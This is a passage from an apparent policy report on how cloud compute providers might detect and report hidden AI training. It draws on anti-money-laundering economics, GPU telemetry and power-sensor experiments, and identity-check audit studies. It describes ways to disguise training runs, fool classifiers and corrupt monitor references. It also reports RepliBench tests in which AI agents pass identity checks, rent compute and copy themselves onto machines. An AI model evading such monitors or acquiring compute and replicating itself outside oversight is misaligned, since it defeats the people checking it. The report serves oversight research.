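Banks face similarly many ambiguous cases, and the law penalises them for failing to report. The economist Előd Takáts studied how this affects their reports in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2007), an International Monetary Fund working paper that presented the first formal analysis of money laundering enforcement. The 2011 journal version concludes that "more reports can mean less information".

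He set out the formulas in a 2006 draft. The model has two players, a bank and a government, and one transaction that may be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of guilt. It then decides whether to file a report, at a further cost. The government sees only whether there is a report, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows, and then decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, but does not fine it for reporting an innocent customer.

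Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering (an unrealistically high share, chosen to keep the numbers round). Monitoring costs the bank $10 per transaction, and filing a report costs $100. If monitoring gives the right signal 90 per cent of the time, it marks 180 transactions as suspicious, of which 90 are laundering and 90 are legitimate. Of the 820 others, 10 are laundering, or 1.2 per cent.

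Each successful prosecution is worth $32,000 to society. An investigation that has a chance *I* of finding the truth costs the government $10,000 × *I*². The government does best by choosing:

*I* = (probability of guilt × 32,000) ÷ (2 × 10,000)

If the bank reports only suspicious transactions, the government investigates each of those hard enough to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the truth, and each of the others only enough to have a chance of about 2 per cent. If the reports are uninformative, every transaction has the same 10 per cent probability of guilt, and the government investigates each one enough to have a 16 per cent chance of finding the truth.

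The bank weighs the $100 filing cost against the fine it can expect if it stays silent. For an unsuspicious transaction, the expected fine is 1.2 per cent (the chance of guilt) times 2 per cent (the chance of discovery) times the full fine. If the full fine is $100,000, the expected fine is about $24 for an unsuspicious transaction and about $980 for a suspicious one, so the bank reports only suspicious transactions. If the full fine is $1 million, the expected fine is about $238 even for an unsuspicious transaction, so the bank reports everything.

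| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | 16 |
| $100,000 | Reports suspicious transactions | 180 | 72 |
| $1 million | Reports every transaction | 1,000 | 16 |

The number caught falls from 72 to 16 because the government can no longer aim its investigations and, since they have become less productive, also spends less on them. If it kept its spending at the earlier level, it would catch about 34.

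In this example, any fine between about $16,000 and $420,000 gives the good result. The upper limit falls as laundering becomes more harmful, because a government more worried about laundering investigates more, even where there is no report. A bank that fails to report is then more likely to be caught, so the same fine puts more pressure on it to report. If the value of a prosecution rose by a fifth, the limit would fall to about $350,000. Takáts concludes that the USA Patriot Act, which raised penalties after the attacks of September 2001, may have been counterproductive.

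Defensive reporting means filing reports to avoid penalties, without real suspicion. In 2005 FinCEN, which receives US banks' reports, feared that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Takáts also found that fines and reports had risen in the United States while money laundering prosecutions declined after 1999. This fits his model, but prosecutors' priorities also changed in that period, and the national totals are not enough to separate the two explanations.

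### Lower fines or a fee for each report

Takáts's main remedy is to reduce fines. He adds that a government unsure of the right level should choose a low fine over a high one. In the example, the government catches as few launderers with the $1,000 fine as with the $1 million fine, but the higher fine also makes the bank spend $110,000 on monitoring and filing. A related proposal is a safe harbour, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record.

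Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for every report. With the $1 million fine, a $200 fee would raise the cost of a report to $300. That is more than the $238 the bank risks by ignoring an unsuspicious transaction and far less than the roughly $9,800 it risks by ignoring a suspicious one, so the bank would go back to filing 180 reports. He justifies the fee on the grounds that each unnecessary report takes investigators' attention away from all the others. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without making banks poorer on average.

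### Objections and later theory

The case for low fines assumes that banks are honest informants who merely lack motivation. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dirty Money* that some banks choose lax standards because criminals are profitable customers. In their model, a lax bank can attract so many criminals that it files more reports than a strict one. US county data fit this account. Banks filed more reports where they were less profitable or faced more competition, and reports fell where local banks had received windfalls from shale gas in other states.

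Gao and colleagues also found that more reports predicted more money laundering violations by banks later, which they regard as evidence against defensive reporting. This finding is less persuasive, because a bank that expects trouble with its regulator has good reason to file defensively, which would produce the same pattern. Their explanation does undermine Takáts's advice to err on the side of low fines. If criminals seek out banks that do not monitor, a fine that is too low leads to more crime as well as less information.

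Evidence from Italy shows that more pressure on banks does not always make their reports less useful on average. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected Italian banks, before and after their inspections, with banks that had not been inspected. Inspected banks filed about 18 per cent more reports, mainly where the authorities had followed up with a reprimand or a penalty. The Italian authority that receives the reports also rates their risk, and by its ratings high-risk and low-risk reports increased to a similar extent. The banks' own risk ratings rose, however, so they may have partly learned to make their reports look more important. The result is consistent with Takáts, whose model predicts useless reports only above a certain level of pressure, and suggests that Italian banks were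 below that level.

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, read other Italian data from 2009 to 2012 less favourably. In their model, a bank weighs all the evidence about a transaction and reports it if the total passes a bar. A lower bar means more false alarms and fewer missed launderers. Deterrence depends on how much more likely a guilty customer is to be reported than an innocent one, since someone who may be punished anyway has less reason to obey the law. The bar that deters best need not be the one that produces the fewest mistakes. When guilty customers are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, and a higher bar avoids many of them at some cost to deterrence. They conclude that Italian banks favoured deterrence and probably did cry wolf. The number of missed launderers is unknown, though, so they had to infer its decline from the model.

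Gara and colleagues describe a 2009 model by dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro that adds a supervisor who can judge how much effort a bank makes. Fines can then be lower, because punishment no longer depends only on whether the bank missed a launderer. In Rose and Jensen's *Transaction monitoring in search of professional money launderers* (2025), launderers can spend money on avoiding detection. Harsher criminal penalties can then reduce the amount of laundering that banks detect, and wealthy launderers may rarely be caught.

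### Which assumptions hold for compute providers

Compute providers face the same uncertainty that is central to Takáts's model. A provider that sees training on an account declared as inference will seldom know whether the customer is careless or dangerous, so a heavy penalty for missing dangerous customers would push it towards reporting careless ones too.

A bank loses little by reporting a small depositor, but a compute provider that wrongly reports a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year risks losing that customer, which would act like a very large filing fee. For small customers, software could fill in and send reports at almost no cost. If filing cost $5 instead of $100 in the example, the highest safe fine would drop from about $420,000 to $21,000. At $1, no fine would work, because any fine high enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything.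 A single penalty for all customers could therefore produce too many reports about small accounts and too few about the largest ones, where reports are most informative.

Takáts also assumes that nobody can reconstruct later what the bank knew when it decided. Billing records and stored telemetry would let a regulator check much of what a cloud provider saw. The regulator could then punish a provider for ignoring strong evidence, rather than simply for hosting a customer who turned out to be dangerous. This would give the provider less reason to report weak cases. Reports about very large customers could also be more informative than those in the model, because a regulator with a few dozen cases could read the underlying records and call the provider.

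The most doubtful assumption is that the informant is honest. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and partner developers may collude, and lowering the fine or charging a fee per report would make silence even more attractive to them. Takáts's remedies suit a provider with thousands of unrelated small customers. If a provider's largest customer is its own partner, a supervisor who inspects the records directly would address the problem better than any change to the fine.

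## Laboratory tests of telemetry

Researchers who test workload classification usually run the jobs themselves, so they know which ones are training and can count a classifier's mistakes exactly. A provider monitoring its customers' jobs cannot do this. Since 2022, laboratory experiments have reported accuracies from 93 to nearly 100 per cent, but they tested different things, and most of the recent ones used no more than eight chips at a time.

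### The MIT Supercloud

The best-known early accuracy figure, 95 per cent, comes from tests on jobs run on a research computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran and labelled 3,430 jobs and invited others to classify them from seven chip readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their own best method was right 93 per cent of the time using one minute from the middle of each job, but 82 per cent using the first minute, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data similarly. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, then passed 95 per cent by summarising each recording from start to finish.

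All the labelled jobs were training AI models, and the classifier had to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job used. The result shows that simple readings contain a surprising amount of detail about a job. However, the study did not test whether a classifier could tell training from inference, which is the distinction a provider would need to make first.

The figure may also be too high. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings, nearly six per job. Weiss and colleagues trained the classifier on about four-fifths of the recordings and tested it on the rest, but they don't mention keeping all the recordings from one job in the same set. If some jobs had recordings in both sets, the classifier could have scored well by recognising test recordings that were nearly identical to training recordings from other chips on the same job.

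Heim and colleagues cited the 95 per cent figure as a sign that providers could classify workloads, but cautioned that it might not carry over to a commercial data centre. The researchers had mostly generated the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and had tried only a few hardware set-ups. They also warned that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

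### Telling training from inference

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether telemetry can show that a chip is training an AI model, which is what matters to a provider, and they used much more varied hardware. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

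Once a second, their software read nine counters that the chips already contain:

- how busy the processor and the memory were (two readings)
- how much memory the job occupied
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- data moving in and out over the link to the rest of the computer

Reading these counters does not noticeably slow a job, and none of them contains the customer's code or data. Rahman and Tajdari split the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers for each, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell in a regular rhythm. They gave these numbers to a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees, in this case 400. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, and the forest's classification is the one that the most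 trees reach.

The forest's accuracy was 98.2 per cent. This figure, like the recall of 98.9 per cent and the false positive rate of 3.06 per cent used in the earlier calculation, appears to be a rate per window, based on 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs. Each run's windows were all placed in either the training data or the test data, which avoids the possible flaw in the Supercloud result. Simpler methods were less accurate; for example, logistic regression, which adds up weighted readings, reached 89.8 per cent.

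Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2 per cent as a baseline without disguises, but it must include more than 400 disguised runs. It is based on 1,396 runs, and only 983 of their jobs were ordinary; the other 421 were deliberately disguised training jobs. The classifier had usually been trained on other runs with the same disguise. For ordinary jobs alone, they report 100 per cent on new runs of programs in the training data, and an average of 97.6 per cent on programs left out of it. The second figure is the better guide for a provider, whose customers write their own programs.

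The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar chips. When it was trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth, with each model left out in turn, it made no mistakes on eight of the nine. On the B200 it scored 99.4 per cent according to the text and 99.8 per cent according to a table. These scores are higher than the overall figure, which suggests that they cover only undisguised jobs. The training data excluded the chip being tested but probably included many of the same programs. Training on a single GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when the classifier was trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another, but it was often below 50 per cent when the classifier was trained only on a consumer chip and tested on data-centre hardware.

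### Why energy helps, and why it is not enough

Training takes about three times as many operations as inference on the same text, and so roughly three times as much energy, because it includes a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari regard this difference as the firmest basis for detection. Someone hiding a training run can spread the energy over more time or train less, but cannot update the weights without the extra operations.

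A chat service can use as much energy as a training job if it processes three times as many tokens. A provider does not know how many tokens a job has processed, so it cannot identify training from high electricity use alone.

Rahman and Tajdari found that another simple rule, identifying training by its arithmetic intensity, also failed. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, and it is usually high in training. But of 286 set-ups they measured on an H100 that were not training, 101, or 35 per cent, fell within the range typical of training. A language model reading a long prompt processes many tokens at once, as it does in training, so the ratio can be almost identical. The ratio is lower when the model writes an answer, because it produces one token at a time and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.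 A provider that relied on this ratio would therefore confuse a service that summarises long documents with a training run. For this reason, the random forest also needs data on how the readings change over time.

### Jobs in disguise

Rahman and Tajdari alternately improved the disguises and the classifier over five rounds, producing 20 families of disguise. A classifier that had learned only from ordinary jobs caught between none and all of the disguised training, depending on the family. After it had learned from examples of a disguise, it recognised that disguise every time.

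A provider's real adversary may try something new, so Rahman and Tajdari left one family out of the classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on that family.

| Disguised training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Family already known to the classifier | 100% |
| Unseen families, average without the hardest case | 95.2% |
| Unseen families, average with the hardest case | 92.2% |
| Unseen families on several chips at once | At least 99.6% |
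| Hardest case, where the evader knew how the classifier worked | 43–87% |

The result for several chips is the most encouraging for providers, since large training runs need many chips and the regular traffic between them is hard to hide. But the tests covered at most eight chips in one server. The hardest case, which Rahman and Tajdari compare to a developer stealing the classifier from the government, may be less far-fetched than it sounds, because they have released their own classifier so that others can attack it. A provider that used a published detector unchanged would let every customer study it. The provider could train its own version on private data, but would have to keep adding new examples.

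These experiments also gave the defender one advantage, because Rahman and Tajdari knew which jobs were disguised and could use every one of them to improve the classifier. A provider gets such an example only if it discovers the deception by other means.

### Measuring current from outside

The built-in counters are useful only if nobody has falsified them. Several researchers have therefore tried to identify a job from the electricity it draws, using a sensor that the chip's operator cannot tamper with. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified training this way with 97 per cent accuracy on model families that were not in their classifier's training data. Their detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent against the most difficult disguise, but a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

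Kimpson used a different method, which needs no examples of training. He clamped a current sensor to the supply cable of one H200 chip and recorded the current about 200,000 times a second, for 23.4 hours in total. A program then learned what the customer's declared work looked like, in this case inference and idling, and flagged everything else. The bank similarly compared Marlow Tile's deposits with the payments the company had told it to expect.

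The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate with any confidence, but if that rate held across 1,000 chips, each with its own monitor, a provider would get around 2,700 false alarms a day. It would have to combine the signals from many chips before it called anyone.

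**The method depends heavily on its reference recordings.** When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the monitor flagged every window of that legitimate work. A provider's customers change their models and software constantly, so it would have to make new recordings often or accept false alarms after each change. False alarms are at least easy to notice. With other flaws in the reference, which a dishonest operator could introduce deliberately, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms during declared work, so it looked like a working monitor. Kimpson suggests running a known training job periodically to check that the monitor still detects it. In such a test, a working monitor flagged every window and a broken one flagged 0.17 per cent, but one type of corruption passed the check.

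His test used one chip and one model design with 168 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. He also did not test an opponent who tailored a disguise to this detector, the condition in which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did worst.

### How much computing a power meter can rule out

Recognising a type of job is different from measuring how much computing it did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied the second problem and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They describe a chip's power draw as:

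power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter shows only total electricity use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and how far the data must travel inside the machine, so the same total can come from a few operations that use a lot of energy each or many that use little.

Suppose that a customer's declared job could use between 60 and 100 kilowatt-hours, but uses only 60. The customer could then use another 40 kilowatt-hours for undeclared work without making the total look wrong. The number of hidden operations this allows depends on how much energy each one needs.

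Kimpson and colleagues divide the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out by the most computing that the machine could do in the same time in the declared number format. From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, they put this fraction at 1.16 in the worst case, where a meter reading alone would rule out practically nothing. The fraction can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. The worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value most helpful to the cheater, which may be impossible in practice, but they also found a deceptive schedule that hid enough computing to give a fraction of at least 0.41.

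The fraction falls to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions considered, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work under the same conditions. On a cluster of 38,000 H100s over 90 days, even 5.9 per cent of peak capacity is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. That is a sixth of the threshold in the former US executive order, and enough to train 170 biology models of the size discussed earlier.

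This does not contradict Kimpson's other experiment, because training has a rhythm that a fast sensor can pick up even when total energy looks normal. But it does mean that providers should not use power readings as their main method of compute accounting. Their own billing records give a firmer upper limit on compute use.

### Probes and detailed counters

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes a harder situation, in which an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer it sits in. The inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is secretly busy with something else.

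They built four such probes. Three run extra calculations on the chip, which uses power and slows legitimate work. The fourth fills part of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requires an answer that depends on that data. If another program has pushed the data out to the computer's main memory, the answer arrives late. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, a delay that is easy to detect. This probe hardly slowed the chip, but it occupied most of the chip's memory, so a provider could not run it for long on a chip that a customer is paying to use.

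Monfared and colleagues tested the probes alongside language models that were answering requests, but not alongside models being trained. They give no false positive or false negative rates. The probes detect whether a chip is busy or crowded. That could reveal that a machine is in use when it is supposed to be idle, but it would not distinguish one customer's training from another customer's inference.

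*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used far more detailed counters, which record events such as the amount of data that each small step of a calculation loads. Rahman and Tajdari report that this method is 87 to 93 per cent accurate and describe its task as telling different kinds of inference apart. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, has the narrower task of checking whether a model is as large or as small as its operator says. In its tests, the claimed limit is a quarter above or below the true size.

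Such a check could be useful where a customer has attested that it runs only a small model, but it slows jobs too much for routine monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a job that normally takes an hour would take between 13 and 54 hours. The debugging tool that reads the counters was never meant to run all the time. A provider might instead use it for a short spot check, with the customer's consent.

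### From the test bench to the data centre

Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips in a single server. A training run above 10^26 operations would need thousands of such servers, connected by a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain distinctive because the chips have to exchange so much data. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Their 1,404 runs took 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each, while a large training run goes on for weeks, with pauses, hardware failures and changes of method.

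The mix of jobs tested is a bigger worry for false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test services answering many users at once, or the large data-processing jobs that fill much of a real data centre. Their list of ordinary training jobs also omits reinforcement learning, which can look like inference for much of a run. A classifier could miss some reinforcement learning, or flag a customer who openly switches between training and inference. The tests also did not include chips from other makers, such as Google and Amazon.

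Falsified readings are a smaller problem for a cloud provider than for a government inspecting someone else's data centre, because the provider's own software normally collects the counters. The exception is bare metal, where the customer controls the whole machine. Monfared and colleagues warn that anyone with that control can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against skilled tampering as an open research problem.

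None of the experiments tested whether telemetry can distinguish dangerous training from harmless training, so even with a method that scored perfectly, a provider could only identify which customers to ask about their purpose.

Tests of bank software have shown similar limits. Banks cannot publish their customers' payments and do not know which ones were criminal, so Altman, Blanuša and colleagues at IBM (2023), in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, simulated payments among people, companies and banks and labelled every laundered one. In one of these AMLworld datasets, about one transaction in 1,000 was laundering. The best model's F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was about 63 per cent. In a dataset with about half as much laundering, the best score was below 30 per cent.

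A program that flagged nothing would have been 99.9 per cent accurate on the first set, so accuracy is a poor measure there, just as it would be for a provider looking for a few hidden runs.

Once the software is in live use, a bank can no longer calculate an F1 score. It investigates only the payments the software flags, so a launderer the software misses stays in the records as an honest customer. A hidden training run that a provider missed would also be recorded as correctly declared inference. The provider could still run its own training jobs under ordinary-looking accounts and count how many its monitoring detects, much like Kimpson's check with a known job. That would measure recall, but only for the kinds of training its staff thought of trying.

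## Field experiments on identity checks and customer statements

When telemetry suggests that a customer is secretly training a model, the provider's next step is to ask who the customer is and what the model is for. The answers are of little use unless someone checks them. Banks and company-formation agents, the firms that register companies for clients, are already supposed to check such answers. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested thousands of them by writing to them while posing as customers.

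### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has a legal identity but no real business. Most have lawful uses, such as holding assets, but criminals can hide behind one if nobody knows who owns it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, therefore requires countries to make sure the authorities can find the owner. In practice, this depends on company formation agents asking clients for proof of identity.

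For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company confidentially, and nearly all asked which identity documents the agent would need. The researchers counted a certified copy of a passport or similar document as proper identification. In 22 per cent of replies, the agent asked for no documents, and in about 26 per cent the agent asked for some identification but not a certified copy. The remaining replies were split roughly evenly between requests for a certified copy and refusals of the business.

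The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the ordinary version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. The corruption version came from a country such as Uzbekistan, and the consultant worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Yemen and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. The results for agents outside the separate US sample were:

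| Version of the email | Company offered without ID | Some ID required | Certified ID required | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
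| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Agents who stayed silent might have been screening out suspicious customers. To find out, the researchers sent those who had never replied a message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 per cent ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Risk did explain some of it, since the terrorism version of the original message got noticeably fewer replies than the ordinary one.

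**Agents did not check risky customers more closely.** They were as likely to offer an anonymous company to the customer with an obvious corruption risk as to the ordinary one. Fewer agents asked the risky customer for certified documents, but mainly because fewer replied to him. Among those who replied, about a third asked for certified documents in both cases. In the terrorism version, agents made fewer anonymous offers but also asked for identification less often.

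Telling agents about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of it was probably not the main problem. Mentioning FATF penalties did not significantly reduce anonymous offers either. In the US sample, however, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut them from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of emails. The share of agents who asked for identification barely changed, at 1.9 per cent with the ordinary email (16 of 829) and 2.5 per cent with this one (14 of 553), but the share who did not reply rose from 73 to 80 per cent. Agents seem to have responded to the threat of a credible enforcer by avoiding the customer rather than checking his identity.

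Findley and colleagues also conclude that many agents can be bribed, because offering extra money reduced their requests for certified documents. The table supports this only weakly, because agents' offers of anonymous companies also fell, though not significantly in statistical terms. The money therefore did not make an anonymous company easier to get.

The differences between countries were larger than most of the differences between emails. A customer would have to approach about 8 agents in rich countries to get one anonymous offer, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer, while only 10 of the 1,722 agents in the US sample asked for certified documents. The researchers note that several countries that regulate their agents had near-perfect records. This comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment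 of emails, because the countries also differ in other ways, but it suggests that firms check their customers better when they are regulated. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) adds that firms in tax havens did respond to mentions of international law.

### Opening a bank account

Banks face closer supervision and much larger fines than formation agents, which might make them more careful. Findley, Nielson and Sharman studied banks in their next experiment, described in the draft paper *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021). They set up real companies in places with very different reputations, then asked about 5,000 banks for accounts, contacting each bank three times.

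Companies from Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. Others came from tax havens, from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh to represent corruption risk, and from Pakistan to represent terrorism risk. Some emails mentioned rules or penalties, and some insisted that the owner's identity would stay secret. The researchers also varied the company's stated turnover between $500,000 and $30 million.

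The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 per cent. Only the demand for secrecy and the link to Pakistan clearly made them more likely to refuse. In both cases they also made fewer offers of any kind, with or without proper identification. They did not ask the risky customers for more proof. Mentions of rules and penalties had no clear effect, and neither did turnover. The 116 scholars asked to predict the results had expected much stronger reactions to risk.

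Even the result for Pakistan is hard to interpret. One of the two Pakistani entities was a company whose registration was still unfinished after two years, and the researchers told the banks this. A bank could have refused it for that reason alone.

In a summary of the final article, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) confirm that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk customers, if at all. They think that banks follow fixed routines, with staff working through the same checklist for every company. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes a similar complaint from FATF's president, who said that most supervisors and compliance officers take "a basic tick-box approach".

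The researchers also take the banks' lack of response to turnover as evidence that banks don't simply weigh profit against risk. This is less convincing, because a consultancy's turnover is a poor guide to what a bank would earn from it. A compute provider would know exactly how much a large contract was worth, so it might be more tempted to overlook a problem.

About a third of the replies from banks that asked for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). These banks might have accepted a passport from the employee who wrote the email.

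Both experiments measured how firms answered an unexpected email. A bank might ask harder questions before opening the account, so the results do not show how many criminals would have succeeded.

### How to test compute providers

The experiments did not include compute providers, whose checks could be better or worse than a bank's. Egan and Heim think providers may already do something like a KYC check for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, to make sure they get paid. But a customer who rents one server through a website may never deal with a person.

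Researchers could adapt the bank experiment by registering several companies and asking providers for different amounts of hardware. They could vary each company's home country and stated purpose at random, and record:

- how much hardware a customer can rent before the provider asks for more than a payment card
- whether the provider asks about the beneficial owner or accepts documents from whoever placed the order
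- whether it compares the documents with an outside source
- whether signs of risk lead to more questions, a refusal or no change
- whether it reacts when the customer's use contradicts the stated purpose.

The researchers could not test the last point by email, so they would have to rent hardware, declare that they wanted it for inference and then run a harmless training job.

The small number of providers would limit what such an audit could find. With 100 rental firms in two groups of 50, researchers could just about detect a difference if 40 per cent of firms in one group and 60 per cent in the other asked for identification. To reliably detect an effect as small as that of mentioning the US tax authority, they would need about 1,100 firms in each group. An audit of compute providers would therefore be better at measuring how common basic checks are than at finding out what improves them.

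### When the customer is an AI agent

A provider's identity check may also have to stop an AI agent trying to rent hardware for itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures some of the skills an agent would need for this with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tasks include passing KYC checks at financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

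AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. These rates combine several skills, so success at identity checks alone could have been higher or lower. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto the rented machines and keeping their access.

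The tests are simplified, and AISI thought the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in the real world, but models have improved considerably since then. A provider should therefore not treat a completed web form and an uploaded document as good evidence that a responsible person is behind an order. Calling the company on a phone number from an independent source would be a harder test for the agent.

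### Egan and Heim's proposal in detail

Egan and Heim hoped that KYC checks would also keep AI agents from renting hardware on their own, because every customer would have to be a genuine legal entity. But their full checks start only at the GPT-4-sized threshold, which corresponds to a training run costing an estimated $50 million, so they would not cover an agent that needed only one server. For smaller customers, Egan and Heim suggest a lighter identity check based on the US order of January 2021.

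The threshold counts all the computing power a customer buys, which Egan and Heim guessed might be two to four times the amount used in the final training run. Denain and Wu's later spending figures suggest that the ratio can be much higher. Some customers would therefore go through the full checks without having trained a model as large as the threshold is meant to catch. This seems tolerable, since there would still be few such customers, and companies of that size already have their documents ready for their banks.

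The provider would collect three kinds of information:

- **The company:** its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors, senior managers and board members.
- **Its key staff and beneficial owners:** their full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers.
- **The intended use:** a general description and, where the customer rents the hardware on to others, details of those users.

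It would then compare the identity details with government registers at home and abroad. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off its access. It would also keep watching for orders larger than the stated project needed, or signs of training by a customer that had declared only inference. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, consider this an advantage over selling chips, because a seller cannot control who uses a chip after it is resold.

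Providers would have to report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having owners in a country of concern, unclear funding, and requesting far more computing power than the leading models need. The bank experiment gives reason to doubt that such a list would be enough. The researchers based most of their risky customers on the warning signs in FATF's guidance, and banks still treated them much like other customers.

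Egan and Heim also propose government spot checks on customers, rewards for whistleblowers and substantial fines for providers that deliberately break the rules. The experiments with formation agents support inspections more than fines. Agents checked identity best in some of the places that regulate them, whereas the threat of the tax authority mostly led them not to reply. If providers reacted the same way, heavier fines would lead them to turn away unfamiliar customers without learning anything more about them.

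### Ownership registers in 2026

A provider can easily confirm that a company exists, but finding out who owns it is harder. Egan and Heim expected a US rule, due to begin in January 2024, to help by making companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN.

The US government has since abandoned most of that plan. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* that US companies no longer have to report their beneficial owners and that FinCEN will delete the information it already holds on US persons. According to *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the duty remains only for certain companies formed abroad and registered in the United States. Even they do not have to name their American owners. A provider that wants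 to know who owns a US company will usually have to ask the company or pay for an investigation.

EU countries still keep ownership registers, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to them in November 2022 because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to the authorities, to banks and other businesses with AML duties, and to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating financial crime. Member states had until July 2026 to put the access rules into national law. Renting out chips does not by itself give compute providers AML duties, so they would normally have to show a legitimate interest.

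A register's reliability also depends on how well its entries are checked. Findley and colleagues found that the British register, which did not require proof at the time, listed a Mr Jesus Christ resident in "Heaven". If a customer has given the same false name to the register and to the provider, comparing the two will not reveal that it is false.

Public ownership registers spread during the 2010s, but a repeat of the experiment with formation agents in 2020 and 2021 showed no sign that anonymous companies had become harder to get. In the new round, 10 per cent of emails led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7 per cent a decade earlier. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two rounds used different lists of agents, so this is only weak evidence that checks got worse.

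### The value of a statement that may be false

An attestation can be useful even if the provider cannot verify it. It records who asked for the hardware, what they said they would do with it and who took responsibility. If a dangerous model appears later, investigators can start with the person named and compare the statement with what the customer told other providers.

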